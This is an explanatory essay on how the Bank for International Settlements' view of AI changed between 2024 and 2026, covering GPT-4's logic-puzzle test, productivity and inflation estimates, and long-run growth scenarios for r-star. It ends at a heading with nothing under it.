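# How the Bank for International Settlements' view of AI changed between its 2024 and 2026 annual reports

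## The BIS, its annual report and what it thought AI could do

The Bank for International Settlements, or BIS, is a bank whose only shareholders are central banks. It was founded in 1930 and is based in Basel, Switzerland. Its 63 members, whose countries together produce about 95% of world GDP, include the Board of Governors of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the People's Bank of China and the Reserve Bank of India. The BIS provides its members with banking services, a place to meet and economic research. It describes its mission as supporting their pursuit of monetary and financial stability.

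The BIS publishes an Annual Economic Report every June. In *Strengthening foundations for the future*, the speech presenting the latest edition, the BIS's General Manager, Hernández de Cos (2026), called the report the bank's flagship publication, where it sets out its perspectives on the challenges facing policymakers. The BIS is owned by its member central banks, but a notice on the web page of its *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) states that the report's views "do not necessarily reflect the views of the BIS member central banks". A statement in the report therefore does not commit the Federal Reserve or the Bank of England to anything. BIS staff also publish short research papers during the year, called BIS Bulletins, which give only their authors' views.

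### Two texts, two years apart

The BIS devoted Chapter III of its 2024 annual report to AI. The chapter, *Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), came out on 25 June, five days before the rest of the report. The BIS's press release, *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), called it the report's "special chapter". The chapter covers how language models work, banking and insurance, jobs, inflation and the data that central banks collect. Agustín Carstens was General Manager at the time, and Hyun Song Shin, an economist who had joined the BIS in 2014, was head of research.

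In 2026, Chapter III covered money and stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value against a currency such as the dollar. AI moved into Chapter I, the main account of the world economy. There, the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026) gives AI as one reason growth held up in 2025 and lists the AI investment boom as one of four "pressure points" on the outlook, alongside inflation, financial vulnerabilities and public debt. The two-page Box C sets out how AI might affect growth and interest rates over several decades.

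The people in charge had also changed. Carstens's term ended in June 2025, and Pablo Hernández de Cos, a former governor of the Bank of Spain, succeeded him on 1 July, as the BIS (2024) had announced in November 2024. Hernández de Cos had already discussed AI's risks to financial stability, and a footnote in the 2024 chapter refers readers to that discussion. Shin stepped back from his duties on 22 March 2026 after being nominated to lead the Bank of Korea, according to the BIS's *Statement on the nomination of Hyun Song Shin as Governor* (2026). Frank Smets was acting head of the economics department when the 2026 report appeared on 28 June, according to the BIS's press release, *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026).

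Some of the difference between the two texts may therefore come from new management, and some from their subjects, since a chapter about tariffs, an oil shock and public debt has much less room to explain the technology than a chapter about AI. *Sustaining stability amid uncertainty and fragmentation*, the opening chapter of the BIS's 2025 report, lists key takeaways about trade policy, uncertainty and public finances, but none about AI.

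### The economic terms

Both texts consider AI from the standpoint of a central bank, whose two main concerns are price stability and financial stability. Price stability means inflation that is low and steady enough for people to plan without worrying about it; many central banks aim for about 2% a year. Financial stability means that banks, markets and payment systems keep lending, trading and settling bills even when something goes badly wrong.

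Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. It can rise because each worker has more equipment, or because the economy gets more out of the same workers and equipment. Economists call the second part total factor productivity (TFP): the growth in output that neither more labour nor more capital explains. In the standard textbook model the two measures fit together like this:

growth in output per worker = TFP growth + α × growth in capital per worker

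Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and 1 − α is the labour share, which goes to workers. If the labour share is 60%, α is 0.4. If capital per worker then grows by 2% a year and TFP by 0.5%, output per worker grows by 0.4 × 2% + 0.5% = 1.3%. Building data centres can therefore raise labour productivity even when TFP does not grow, so an estimate of AI's effect on one measure is not an estimate of its effect on the other.

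The last term is r-star, the natural rate of interest. It is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, at which the economy runs at full capacity with stable inflation. If r-star is 1% and inflation is 2%, a central bank that sets its rate at 3% is neither stimulating the economy nor holding it back. Nobody can observe r-star directly, so central banks rely on estimates. Hernández de Cos said in June 2026 that if AI raises r-star and central banks don't raise their rates to match, inflation will probably rise, and that if r-star falls and they don't cut rates, the risk is that inflation will fall.

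### The 2024 judgement

Any forecast of AI's economic effects needs an assumption about what AI can do, because AI's abilities determine which work it makes cheaper or takes over. The BIS acknowledged this in 2024, writing that AI's long-run impact would depend in part on whether AI could eventually do tasks that require deep logical reasoning.

The BIS described the technology as "highly refined prediction machines". A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns words into arrays of numbers and learns from enormous amounts of text which word is likely to come next. For the BIS, this explained why such models are good at finding patterns in material that nobody has sorted into tables. It also explained why they tend to state falsehoods with confidence, since a statistically likely sentence may not be true. Shin (2024), presenting the chapter that June in *Artificial Intelligence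 and the economy*, praised the models' versatility because they could take on new tasks with little or no extra training. But he warned central banks against "magical thinking", because the tools can find hidden patterns only when they have plenty of good data.

The BIS noted an active debate over whether better pattern recognition could ever lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, but argued that AI could transform the economy either way. It also reported disagreement about reasoning. Optimists expected models to exceed human performance in some domains, while sceptics held that a system whose knowledge of the world comes only from language lacks the unspoken understanding that people get from living in it. The BIS's own view was that AI might manage tasks of moderate cognitive difficulty but was "not yet able to perform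 tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment".

That verdict mattered to the economic analysis that followed. The BIS expected AI to benefit workers whose tasks require logical reasoning, such as a nurse who reads X-rays more accurately with AI's help. It expected AI to make tasks such as summarising documents, processing claims and answering standard emails obsolete. If AI can reason too, the two groups of workers have to be separated on some other basis.

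### The puzzle test

The BIS cited its own research as evidence of AI's weakness in reasoning. For *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models*, a BIS Bulletin published in January 2024, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2024) gave a logic puzzle to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Shin was head of research at the BIS when the chapter came out.

The puzzle, known as Cheryl's birthday, went viral in 2015. Cheryl gives her friends Albert and Bernard ten possible dates for her birthday. She tells Albert only the month and Bernard only the day. Albert says he does not know the date, but is sure that Bernard does not know either. Bernard replies that he now knows. Albert then says he knows too. The reader has to find the date.

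| Possible days | Month in the original | Month in the altered version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15, 16, 19 | May | October |
| 17, 18 | June | January |
| 14, 16 | July | April |
| 14, 15, 17 | August | December |

Albert's first remark rules out May and June, because each contains a day, 19 or 18, that occurs only once in the list. Bernard would have known the date at once if Cheryl had told him either number, and Albert can be sure this did not happen only if his month contains neither. Five dates remain. Bernard now knows the answer, so his day cannot be 14, which occurs in both July and August. That leaves 16 July, 15 August and 17 August. Albert now knows it too, so his month cannot be August, which still has two possible dates. The birthday is 16 July. A solver needs to reason about what other people know and what they would have said if the facts had been different.

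Perez-Cruz and Shin gave GPT-4 the puzzle in its original wording three times, clearing the model's memory after each run. GPT-4 solved it every time and explained the solution differently each time, which looked like real understanding. They then changed the names and months but not the days, which made the answer 16 April, and ran the new version three times. In the first run, GPT-4 referred to May and June, which were no longer in the puzzle. It ruled out 19 October but not the other October dates, and answered 17 December. In the second run, it again referred to May and June and gave a wrong answer. In the third, it answered 16 April but gave no valid argument for it. Perez-Cruz and Shin suspected that GPT-4 had solved the original puzzle because the wording was familiar, not because it grasped the logic.

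Six runs of one puzzle is a very small sample. If the wording had made no difference, both wrong dates would still have fallen in the altered version one time in five by chance. The quality of the reasoning is stronger evidence, because all three runs with faulty reasoning used the altered wording, which would happen by chance only one time in twenty. The alteration may also have made the puzzle harder for reasons unrelated to memory. According to the online annex by Perez-Cruz and Shin, Cheryl, Albert and Bernard became Jonnie, John and Jon, which are much easier to mix up.

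They did not try prompts that ask a model to work step by step, though they knew that such prompts can improve results. They said they only wanted to know whether the models of the time could deliver a reliable argument and answer. They argued that better prompting teaches the user how to get the desired answer sooner, much as a teacher learns from a pupil how to teach. Testing GPT-4 without such prompts is a fair way to judge whether a central bank can trust it with an analysis nobody will check, but it is a poor measure of the most that such a model can do.

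The six runs show that a flawless answer to a famous puzzle did not prove that GPT-4 had a general method for solving it. One clear failure on a puzzle with the same structure is enough to show this. The runs could not show that language models in general are unable to reason. Perez-Cruz and Shin were fairly careful about this. They wrote of the "current generation" of models, left open whether larger ones would do better, and predicted that this particular flaw would soon disappear because their own explanation of it would end up in the training text. In the chapter, the BIS kept a "not yet" but dropped most of the other caution. It moved from the finding that models can fail simple logic puzzles to the much broader claim that AI could not do work requiring logic at all.

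### How the judgement aged

The June 2024 verdict, as far as it concerned logic, was out of date within two and a half years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). GPT-4's success in 2024 had raised the suspicion that the model had already read the answer, but there was no earlier proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to read. Judgment is harder to test this way,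 because a computer can check a proof but not a decision to raise interest rates in the middle of an oil shock.

BIS staff were already writing about AI differently in the summer of 2026. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, July 2026) examined what the most advanced models mean for computer security, and Perez-Cruz was again a co-author. One of its key takeaways is that institutions should swiftly adopt such models to review their code and repair its weaknesses. In 2024 Perez-Cruz and Shin had urged caution wherever economic analysis demands rigorous reasoning. Reviewing code differs from analysing an economy, but both take close logical work.

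In Box C, published in June 2026, the BIS went further than any of this. It wrote that the steam engine, electrification and information technology gave workers better tools, but that AI could add to the production of knowledge itself. If AI systems at some point improve their own capabilities and "create" technology and ideas, long-run growth could stop being limited by how fast people come up with new ideas. One of the box's four scenarios, transformative AI, depends on this. In *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech given in Mumbai that September, Hernández de Cos (2026) described the scenario as explosive growth in which AI "autonomously improves itself".

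The BIS described this scenario as possible but did not predict it. Citing the economists Trammell and Korinek, it said the scenario was not a present reality because work that still needs people continues to limit total output. Box C uses an economic model, not a new test of what AI systems can do, and treats self-improving AI as a hypothetical. The 2026 scenario therefore does not strictly contradict the 2024 verdict, which was about the models available then, because it concerns a system that may never exist.

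The main text of the 2026 chapter is harder to reconcile with the earlier view. In it, the BIS wrote that AI, unlike past general-purpose technologies, "competes directly with human cognitive abilities", and that this may leave workers less room to move up to more demanding tasks. In 2024, it had expected workers' gains to come from those tasks.

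## How AI affects productivity and inflation

In 2024 the BIS expected AI to make workers noticeably more productive. It cited estimates that AI would add 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth in output per employee over the following decade. In a footnote, it listed the sources, including Goldman Sachs, and added that the economist Daron Acemoglu had estimated smaller but still positive gains. After ten years, an extra 0.5 points a year would leave output per employee about 5% higher than without AI, and an extra 1.5 points would leave it about 16% higher.

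In 2026 the BIS reported that people who use AI for particular tasks often save 20 to 50% of their time, but that estimated productivity gains for whole economies tend to be below 1%. Part of the apparent drop in the BIS's expectations since 2024 comes from a change of measure. The 2026 graph plots total factor productivity in percentage points a year, while the 2024 range was for labour productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment.

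A rough conversion is possible. In the textbook model, capital per worker eventually grows as fast as output per worker, and the formula for labour productivity then simplifies to:

extra growth in output per worker = extra TFP growth ÷ (1 − α)

*AI and the global economy*, a July 2026 BIS Bulletin by BIS staff (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), puts the median TFP gain at around 0.5 percentage points a year. If α is 0.4, that adds about 0.8 points to annual growth in output per worker, which is within the range from 2024.

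The 2026 annual report also moved Acemoglu's low estimate from the footnote into the graph and dropped the Goldman Sachs report. A month later, Aldasoro and colleagues listed the Goldman Sachs estimate among six estimates of TFP in the Bulletin's online annex, without saying whether they had converted it from labour productivity.

### From tasks to the whole economy

How can a saving of 20 to 50% on a task turn into half a point a year or less? Acemoglu answered with a multiplication in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result in economics by which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's weight. For AI this gives:

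gain in TFP = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

His upper estimate is a productivity gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year. That corresponds to AI changing about 4.6% of the economy's tasks, weighted by value, and making them about 14.4% cheaper (4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%). The share of tasks is small because companies will not find it worthwhile within ten years to use AI for everything it could do. The cost saving is smaller than the time saving because finishing a task sooner saves wages but not the cost of the buildings and machines it requires.

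The share of tasks affected leaves the most room for disagreement. If AI affected 20% of tasks and the cost saving stayed the same, the gain would be 2.9% over the decade, more than four times Acemoglu's figure. Economists can therefore accept the same experimental results and still disagree widely about the gain to the whole economy. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses the same two factors, but with newer studies and a wider range of occupations.

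Acemoglu thought that even 0.66% might be too high, because the early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. The figure may also be too low. Any estimate of the share depends on what AI can do at the time, and the share grows as AI becomes able to do more. The multiplication also leaves out any effect of AI on the pace of invention, which the BIS raised as a possibility in both years.

Data from companies fall between the two extremes. *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, by Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, uses records of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, and finds that adopting AI raised a European firm's labour productivity by 4%. Because successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, the researchers predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms. The 4% is a gain in the level of productivity at firms that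 adopt AI, which is much less than growth of 4% a year at all firms.

### Three kinds of evidence

*Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), the BIS's own study of a single task, programming, covered 1,219 programmers at Ant Group, a large Chinese technology company, over 12 weeks from September 2023. Ant had given a coding assistant called CodeFuse to 335 of them, in two departments. The other 884 worked in departments that had not been told about it. After matching programmers with similar experience and past output, the study found that CodeFuse raised the number of lines of code produced by 55%. CodeFuse wrote about a third of the extra lines, and the study attributed the rest mainly to the time the assistant saved programmers.

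Programmers with up to a year's experience produced 67% more code with the AI assistant. The gain for more senior programmers was too small to distinguish from chance. They accepted the assistant's suggestions about as often as juniors did, but asked for far fewer.

Lines of code measure volume, and a good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines. Ant also gave the tool to two departments it chose, rather than to individuals picked at random, so an unusually busy autumn in those departments would look like an effect of AI. The paper's title described the study as a "field experiment" in 2024 and as a "quasi experiment" in a later version.

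Randomized trials found a smaller gain. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company, with a total of 4,867 software developers. Developers who received a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 points, so the true gain could plausibly range from 6% to 46%.

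*Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2025) compares 16 industries in 56 economies to look for effects on whole industries. It scores each industry for exposure to AI, using American data on the abilities its jobs require, and each country for preparedness, using an International Monetary Fund index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. If AI was already raising growth in 2023, exposed industries should have had the largest growth advantage over other industries in well-prepared countries.

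The study found that when preparedness was one standard deviation higher, the growth gap between a highly exposed industry and a barely exposed one was about two percentage points wider. In a simulation of the same rise in preparedness in every country, which accounted for each country's mix of industries, the boost to growth was on average 0.6 points larger in advanced economies and 0.4 points larger in emerging economies than in Cambodia, where it was smallest.

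Two points is a lot for 2023. The paper cites a survey from that April in which only a third of companies regularly used generative AI in even one part of the business. Well-prepared countries differ from others in many ways, and their banks or schools may have grown faster that year for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper checks for industrial robots but doesn't check the years before generative AI, which could have shown whether the pattern was already there. It also measures growth in value added (output minus purchased inputs), which can rise without any gain in TFP.

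In the 2026 chapter, the BIS compared US sectors and found that those more exposed to AI had larger productivity gains after the third quarter of 2024 and slower employment growth. In the July Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues put the employment gap between high-exposure and low-exposure sectors at around 0.8 percentage points over two years.

The measure of exposure, the proportion of data scientists among a sector's employees, is crude. A call centre where a chatbot handles half the customers may employ no data scientists, and would then count as unexposed. Technology and finance companies employ many, and may have slowed their hiring for reasons other than AI. The two findings are also not independent, because productivity is output divided by labour. A sector that holds its output steady and hires less will show a productivity gain whatever its reason for hiring less.

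### The 2024 model of inflation

If productivity rises, an economy can produce more without higher prices, unless spending rises even faster. The BIS based its 2024 account of inflation on a model that four of its economists presented in *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024).

The paper first scores each industry's exposure to AI, using a survey about which of 52 workplace abilities AI could help with. Finance and insurance score near the top, and farming near the bottom. The 56-economy study later reused these scores. The paper then models an American economy in which industries buy from one another, households work, save and spend, and a central bank adjusts its interest rate to inflation and economic activity. In the model, AI raises total factor productivity growth for ten years, with larger gains in more exposed industries.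 Productivity then stays at its higher level.

The path of inflation depends on whether households and firms see the gains coming. If they do not, events follow this order:

1. Productivity rises, and firms can produce more at lower cost.
2. Households do not know that they will be richer later, so they spend only a little more. Supply runs ahead of demand and inflation falls.
3. The central bank cuts its interest rate.
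4. Wages, consumption and investment grow until demand catches up. Inflation rises moderately, and the central bank raises its rate above the starting level.

If households do expect the gains, they start spending their future income before the economy can produce the extra goods, so inflation rises immediately. Higher consumption leaves less output for investment, so investment takes time to pick up and output grows more slowly at first. In the long run, the outcome is the same in both cases.

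In the model, an industry's exposure to AI had little to do with how much it eventually grew. Who buys its products mattered more. According to the summary of *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation*, output grew twice as much when AI improved industries that make consumer goods as when it improved those that make investment goods, for the same gain in overall productivity. The model assumes the size of that gain, so it isn't evidence of how large the gain will be.

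The BIS considered the first path, in which inflation falls, more likely because earlier general-purpose technologies had lowered inflation at first. It also thought job losses could make the fall last longer. People who lose their jobs to AI spend less until they find new ones, and the search takes longer if the new jobs require different skills. Some might never work again without retraining.

This argument was added to the model. Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues explained in a policy brief, *Artificial intelligence, labour markets and inflation*, that exposure scores of this kind do not distinguish between occupations where AI helps workers and those where it replaces them.

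The BIS also considered how companies set prices. Research by the economist Alberto Cavallo had shown that large online retailers use algorithms that change prices more often and keep them more uniform across locations. These retailers adjust quickly when fuel costs or exchange rates move. If smaller companies adopt the same tools, both increases and decreases in costs will reach consumers faster. This would affect how quickly inflation responds to shocks more than its average level, and central banks would have less time to judge whether a shock will pass. The 2026 chapter does not return to the subject, although an oil shock that year would have been a good opportunity to test the idea.

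### What happened in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 an AI boom was under way, and the effects the BIS could measure were mostly on demand. By some estimates, AI-related investment added roughly one percentage point to US growth in 2025. That figure must include more than data centres, because total US spending on data centres and factories for IT equipment had reached only 0.8% of GDP, according to Aldasoro and colleagues in the July Bulletin. American companies also imported much of their hardware. Imported hardware counts towards investment but not US output, so the net boost to growth was smaller unless the estimates already allow for this.

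Rising share prices added to the demand, because households that owned shares felt richer and spent more. AI companies grew from 24% of the US stock market's value in 2022 to 40% in 2025. The BIS wrote that demand for computing power was already pushing up electricity prices and the cost of other inputs. The prices of American exports with a high AI content, such as chips and servers, rose over two years while other export prices were flat or falling.

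The events of 2025 match neither path in the 2024 model. On the path the BIS thought more likely, productivity rises first and inflation falls because spending lags, but in 2025 spending rose while the productivity gains were still uncertain. On the other path, households anticipate the gains and consume more at the expense of investment, but in 2025 investment led the rise in spending. The Bulletin's annex shows that countries better prepared for AI tended to see consumption fall as a share of GDP.

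The model does not capture this because productivity in it rises by itself and investment responds. In reality, companies had to build the data centres before anyone knew how large the gains would be. Investors and technology companies acted on the expected gains, while many households felt the effect only through their shares. This still put upward pressure on inflation, as on the model's second path.

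AI's contribution to inflation is hard to establish because other things were raising prices at the same time. Before the war in the Middle East began in late February 2026, inflation in most economies was at or approaching central banks' targets. The United States was an exception, but it had also raised tariffs sharply, and the BIS cites estimates that the firms most affected passed about a third of the extra cost on to consumers. The war then closed the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for the world's oil, which raised global inflation by half a percentage point and the prices of plastics and fertilisers by 50%. Electricity prices after February are especially difficult to interpret, since data centres and more expensive fuel can both raise them.

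In the Bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues wrote that AI may already be raising inflation modestly. They thought it could push inflation up first and bring it down later, as productivity gains spread. The BIS had considered the opposite order more likely in 2024, and two of the Bulletin's four authors, Aldasoro and Gambacorta, had helped build the earlier model. Aldasoro and colleagues also cautioned that inflation could rise less, or even fall, if productivity grows faster than people expect or if households save more because they fear losing their jobs. In 2024, the concern had been spending by people who had already lost their jobs.

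### Signals that central banks can no longer read easily

The Bulletin's main conclusion is that AI makes the signals central banks use harder to interpret, because it affects demand and supply at the same time. Suppose an economy's capacity has been growing by 2% a year and its output now grows by 3%. If AI has raised capacity growth to 3%, the central bank can leave interest rates alone. If the extra percentage point comes from building data centres, the same 3% growth means demand is outrunning capacity, and inflation is likely to rise.

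Unemployment is just as hard to interpret. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose by 0.75 percentage points in countries that scored high for AI preparedness and stayed flat in those that scored low. Lower interest rates will help if the cause is weak demand, but if people are out of work because they lack the skills that employers now want, lower rates will do much less and may mostly raise prices. AI may also change r-star, the natural rate of interest.

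Central bankers were openly unsure how AI would affect productivity and inflation. Reuters' *AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026) described AI as the big unknown in almost every conversation at the European Central Bank's annual conference in Portugal that summer.

A central bank that overestimates the gain in capacity, or underestimates demand, will keep interest rates too low and let inflation rise. One that makes the opposite mistake will hold back growth unnecessarily. The Bulletin suggested that central banks move gradually and let the data guide them. This limits the damage from a wrong guess, but AI has made the data harder to interpret, and a central bank that waits for them to become clear will act late if demand is too strong.

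## The long-run growth scenarios of 2026

In the BIS's 2024 model, AI raised productivity growth for ten years and then stopped. In Box C of the 2026 report, the BIS looked as far ahead as 2060 and considered scenarios in which AI's effect on growth lasts, keeps accelerating or reverses. Which scenario occurs matters to central banks well before 2060, because households and companies spend and invest today according to the growth they expect.

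### The model behind Box C

The simulations come from *Transformative AI, demand bottlenecks and R-star*, a paper by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul that the BIS lists as unpublished. Box C has three graphs and a written description, but no equations.

In the model, production consists of tasks, and AI capital (the machines and software used for AI) can take over a rising share of them. Workers spend more of each extra dollar than capital owners do, so total spending depends on how income is divided between them.

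A firm invests in automating another task only if it expects the profits to cover the cost. Suppose a $100 million investment leads to a product with sales of $150 million a year, at a 20% profit margin, for four years until a better product replaces it. The total profit is $120 million, so the firm invests. If it expects sales to be a quarter lower because many customers have lost their wages, the profit is only $90 million and it does not invest. The same happens if competition cuts the profit margin to 15%, or if the product is obsolete after three years. The BIS says r-star depends on three corresponding unknowns: how much innovation relies on consumers, how fast competition erodes margins and how fast AI products become obsolete.

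The BIS set trend productivity, profit margins and product turnover to standard empirical values, and matched the starting labour share and r-star to data and existing estimates. It then generated the scenarios by varying the scope of automation and the degree to which innovation depends on consumer demand. It did not publish the values behind each scenario, but its descriptions suggest that growth stays close to past rates if AI can take over only some tasks. If AI can take over nearly all tasks, growth appears to take off when innovation is profitable without more consumer spending, and to slow eventually when it is not.

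### The four scenarios

| Scenario | Output growth | Labour share | r-star | Inflation pressure from AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Business as usual | Stays at 2% a year | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Unchanged | None |
| Bounded productivity boost | Permanently higher by a constant margin | Falls less than in the demand bottleneck, if at all | Rises | Upward |
| Transformative AI | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero | Rises | Upward |
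| Demand bottleneck | Rises, then falls below 2% | Falls, but less than with transformative AI | Rises, then falls below its starting level | Upward, then downward |

In the business-as-usual scenario, people remain the input that limits output. AI could still be useful, since the 2% growth trend already includes the effects of electricity and computers, and AI may be what keeps it going. Hernández de Cos left this scenario out when he described the others in Mumbai.

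The bounded productivity boost is a permanent rise in trend growth, which the BIS says has not occurred since the Industrial Revolution. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, said the critical question is whether AI raises the level of capacity once or brings a sustained acceleration in growth. The difference takes decades to become large. An extra half point of growth a year for ten years leaves the economy about 5% larger permanently. If the extra half point continues indefinitely, the economy is about 18% larger by 2060 and 63% larger after a century. Studies of AI's effect over the next decade therefore can't show that the bounded boost is likely, even when they find a gain of the same size.

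R-star rises in this scenario because new equipment earns more when productivity grows faster, so companies want to borrow and invest more. Inflation rises if the expected gains raise spending more than they raise supply.

Growth under transformative AI has no upper limit in principle, but the BIS's graph shows surprisingly modest growth up to 2060, where its time axis ends. The growth axis is labelled only up to 5%, so unless the curve runs off the top, "explosive" growth reaches at most about 5% a year by then, which is slower than China grew for decades. An economy growing at 5% doubles in 14 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. The scenario is extreme because of what happens after 2060. If growth rose from 2% in 2026 to 5% in 2060 and kept rising at the same proportional rate, it would pass 10% in the mid-2080s. The graph of r-star is for 2040, and its axis stops at 2%. With inflation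 at 2%, that would mean a neutral policy rate of no more than about 4%, a level central banks have dealt with many times.

In the demand bottleneck scenario, growth first rises and then drops below its pre-AI trend as automation stalls. Hernández de Cos put this more strongly in September, saying that productivity gains and output "stall". But the labels on the growth axis start at 1%, which suggests that output in the BIS's simulation is still growing in 2060.

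The BIS did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, so the graph is not a forecast with a range around it. Anthropic also assigned none to its own economic scenarios, explaining that they are meant for comparing the consequences of different assumptions.

Today's interest rates are little help in choosing among the four scenarios. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, note that many estimates of US r-star have risen by roughly one percentage point since 2020. A rise fits the bounded boost, transformative AI and the early years of the demand bottleneck equally well. It may also have little to do with AI. A paper by the economist Lukasz Rachel, summarised by Brookings (2025), lists government borrowing and deglobalisation, as well as AI investment, among the forces that could push the rate up.

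### Self-reinforcing growth and weak links

The case for explosive growth starts from what normally limits growth. If a company keeps buying machines but hires nobody to run them, each new machine adds less to output than the last. Long-run growth in output per worker therefore depends on better technology, which until now has depended on people having ideas.

Machines that could do all the work, including building more machines, would remove this limit. Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the research on this possibility in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In the simplest textbook version, growth is then:

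growth in output = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

If the economy invests 20% of its output, each dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output a year, and 5% of capital wears out each year, then growth is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 5%. Growth continues at that rate without new ideas because the stock of machines keeps growing. If AI also improves the technology until each dollar of capital produces a dollar a year, growth rises to 15%, and it keeps rising if the technology keeps improving.

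The review finds that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically and cut the labour share. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. This matters for Box C, where the BIS introduces its transformative scenario with AI that creates technology and ideas. Growth might not take off if AI does the research but people still have to build the factories and staff the hospitals.

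A falling labour share does not necessarily mean falling wages. If output rises from 100 to 1,000 while the labour share drops from 60% to 10%, total wages rise from 60 to 100. The review concludes that wages could rise or fall, depending partly on how scarce natural resources are.

The BIS took its main supply-side counter-argument from *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), by the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. If tasks are strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without the others, the slowest task limits the whole economy. Suppose a laboratory needs four hours to design an experiment and four hours to run it, so it completes one in an eight-hour day. If AI makes the design instant, the staff can spend all eight hours running experiments and complete two. Improving the AI designer further adds nothing, because design already takes no time.

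In general, with fixed proportions, the gain is:

output after automation ÷ output before = 1 ÷ (1 − share of working time automated)

Automating 50% of the time that work takes doubles output, automating 90% raises it tenfold and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. Weak links therefore hold back growth while important tasks still need people, but the gains become very large as the last of those tasks are automated. The argument is a strong reason to expect explosive growth to be delayed, but a weaker reason to rule it out permanently.

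The same limit applies within research. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. AI could therefore transform software design while clinical trials still slow drug development.

### The demand argument

These theories concern what an economy can produce and assume that somebody will buy it. The demand bottleneck drops that assumption. In 2024, the BIS worried that people who lost their jobs to AI would spend less until they found new ones, but in Box C the loss of spending can become permanent.

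Suppose workers spend 95 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 50. If automation moves $10 of income from workers to owners, workers cut their spending by $9.50 and owners raise theirs by $5, so consumption falls by $4.50 and saving rises by the same amount. If companies borrow that money and invest it, total spending does not fall. This is roughly what happens early in the BIS's scenario, when income moves from wages into further AI investment and r-star rises. But companies then have to sell what the new capacity produces, and in the scenario the consumers who would have bought it have lost income. Once firms expect this weak demand, they stop automating.

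Fornaro and Wolf (2026) built a related model in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, which the BIS cites in a footnote to Box C. In their numerical example, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. They first suppose that the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed. Demand then falls because income shifts from workers, who spend everything they earn, to capital owners, who save much of theirs. Output eventually settles about 7% below its starting level, despite the higher potential. If output started at 100, capital owners still receive about 40 (43% of 93), while workers' income falls from 60 to 53.

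Fornaro and Wolf call this a paradox of productivity. Each firm automates to cut costs and raise profits, but when all firms automate, they lose customers, and their owners as a group gain nothing.

If the central bank instead adjusts its rate to keep everyone employed, the slump turns into a boom. The natural rate rises at first, because companies invest heavily, and later falls below its old level, because workers' demand is weak. It follows the same path in the BIS's demand bottleneck. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, since both models assume that automation shifts income to people who spend less of it.

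Inflation also rises at first in the full-employment version, but for a different reason than in Box C. In the BIS's account, households and firms spend in anticipation of higher productivity. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, firms need fewer workers, so real wages must fall to keep everyone employed. Employers are slow to cut nominal wages, so the fall comes through higher prices.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, found that competing firms would not hold back from automating even if they foresaw the loss of customers. If an AI system does the job of a $100-a-day worker for $30, the firm saves $70 a day. With the paper's illustrative values, new work or benefits replace 30% of the lost wage, and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten equal firms share the market, only $3.50 of that loss falls on the firm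 that automated, so it replaces the worker even when this leaves the industry as a whole worse off. With very many competitors, firms in this example automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profits.

This result and the one in Box C, where foresight makes firms stop, can both hold because the firms are making different decisions. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a firm cuts the cost of what it already produces, and it saves the same amount however weak total demand becomes. In Box C, a firm pays for an innovation in advance and has to recover the money from future sales. An economy could therefore have too many layoffs and too little innovation at once. The model in *The AI investment race* (2026) instead produces too much investment, because firms compete for a few dominant positions.

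### Objections to the demand bottleneck

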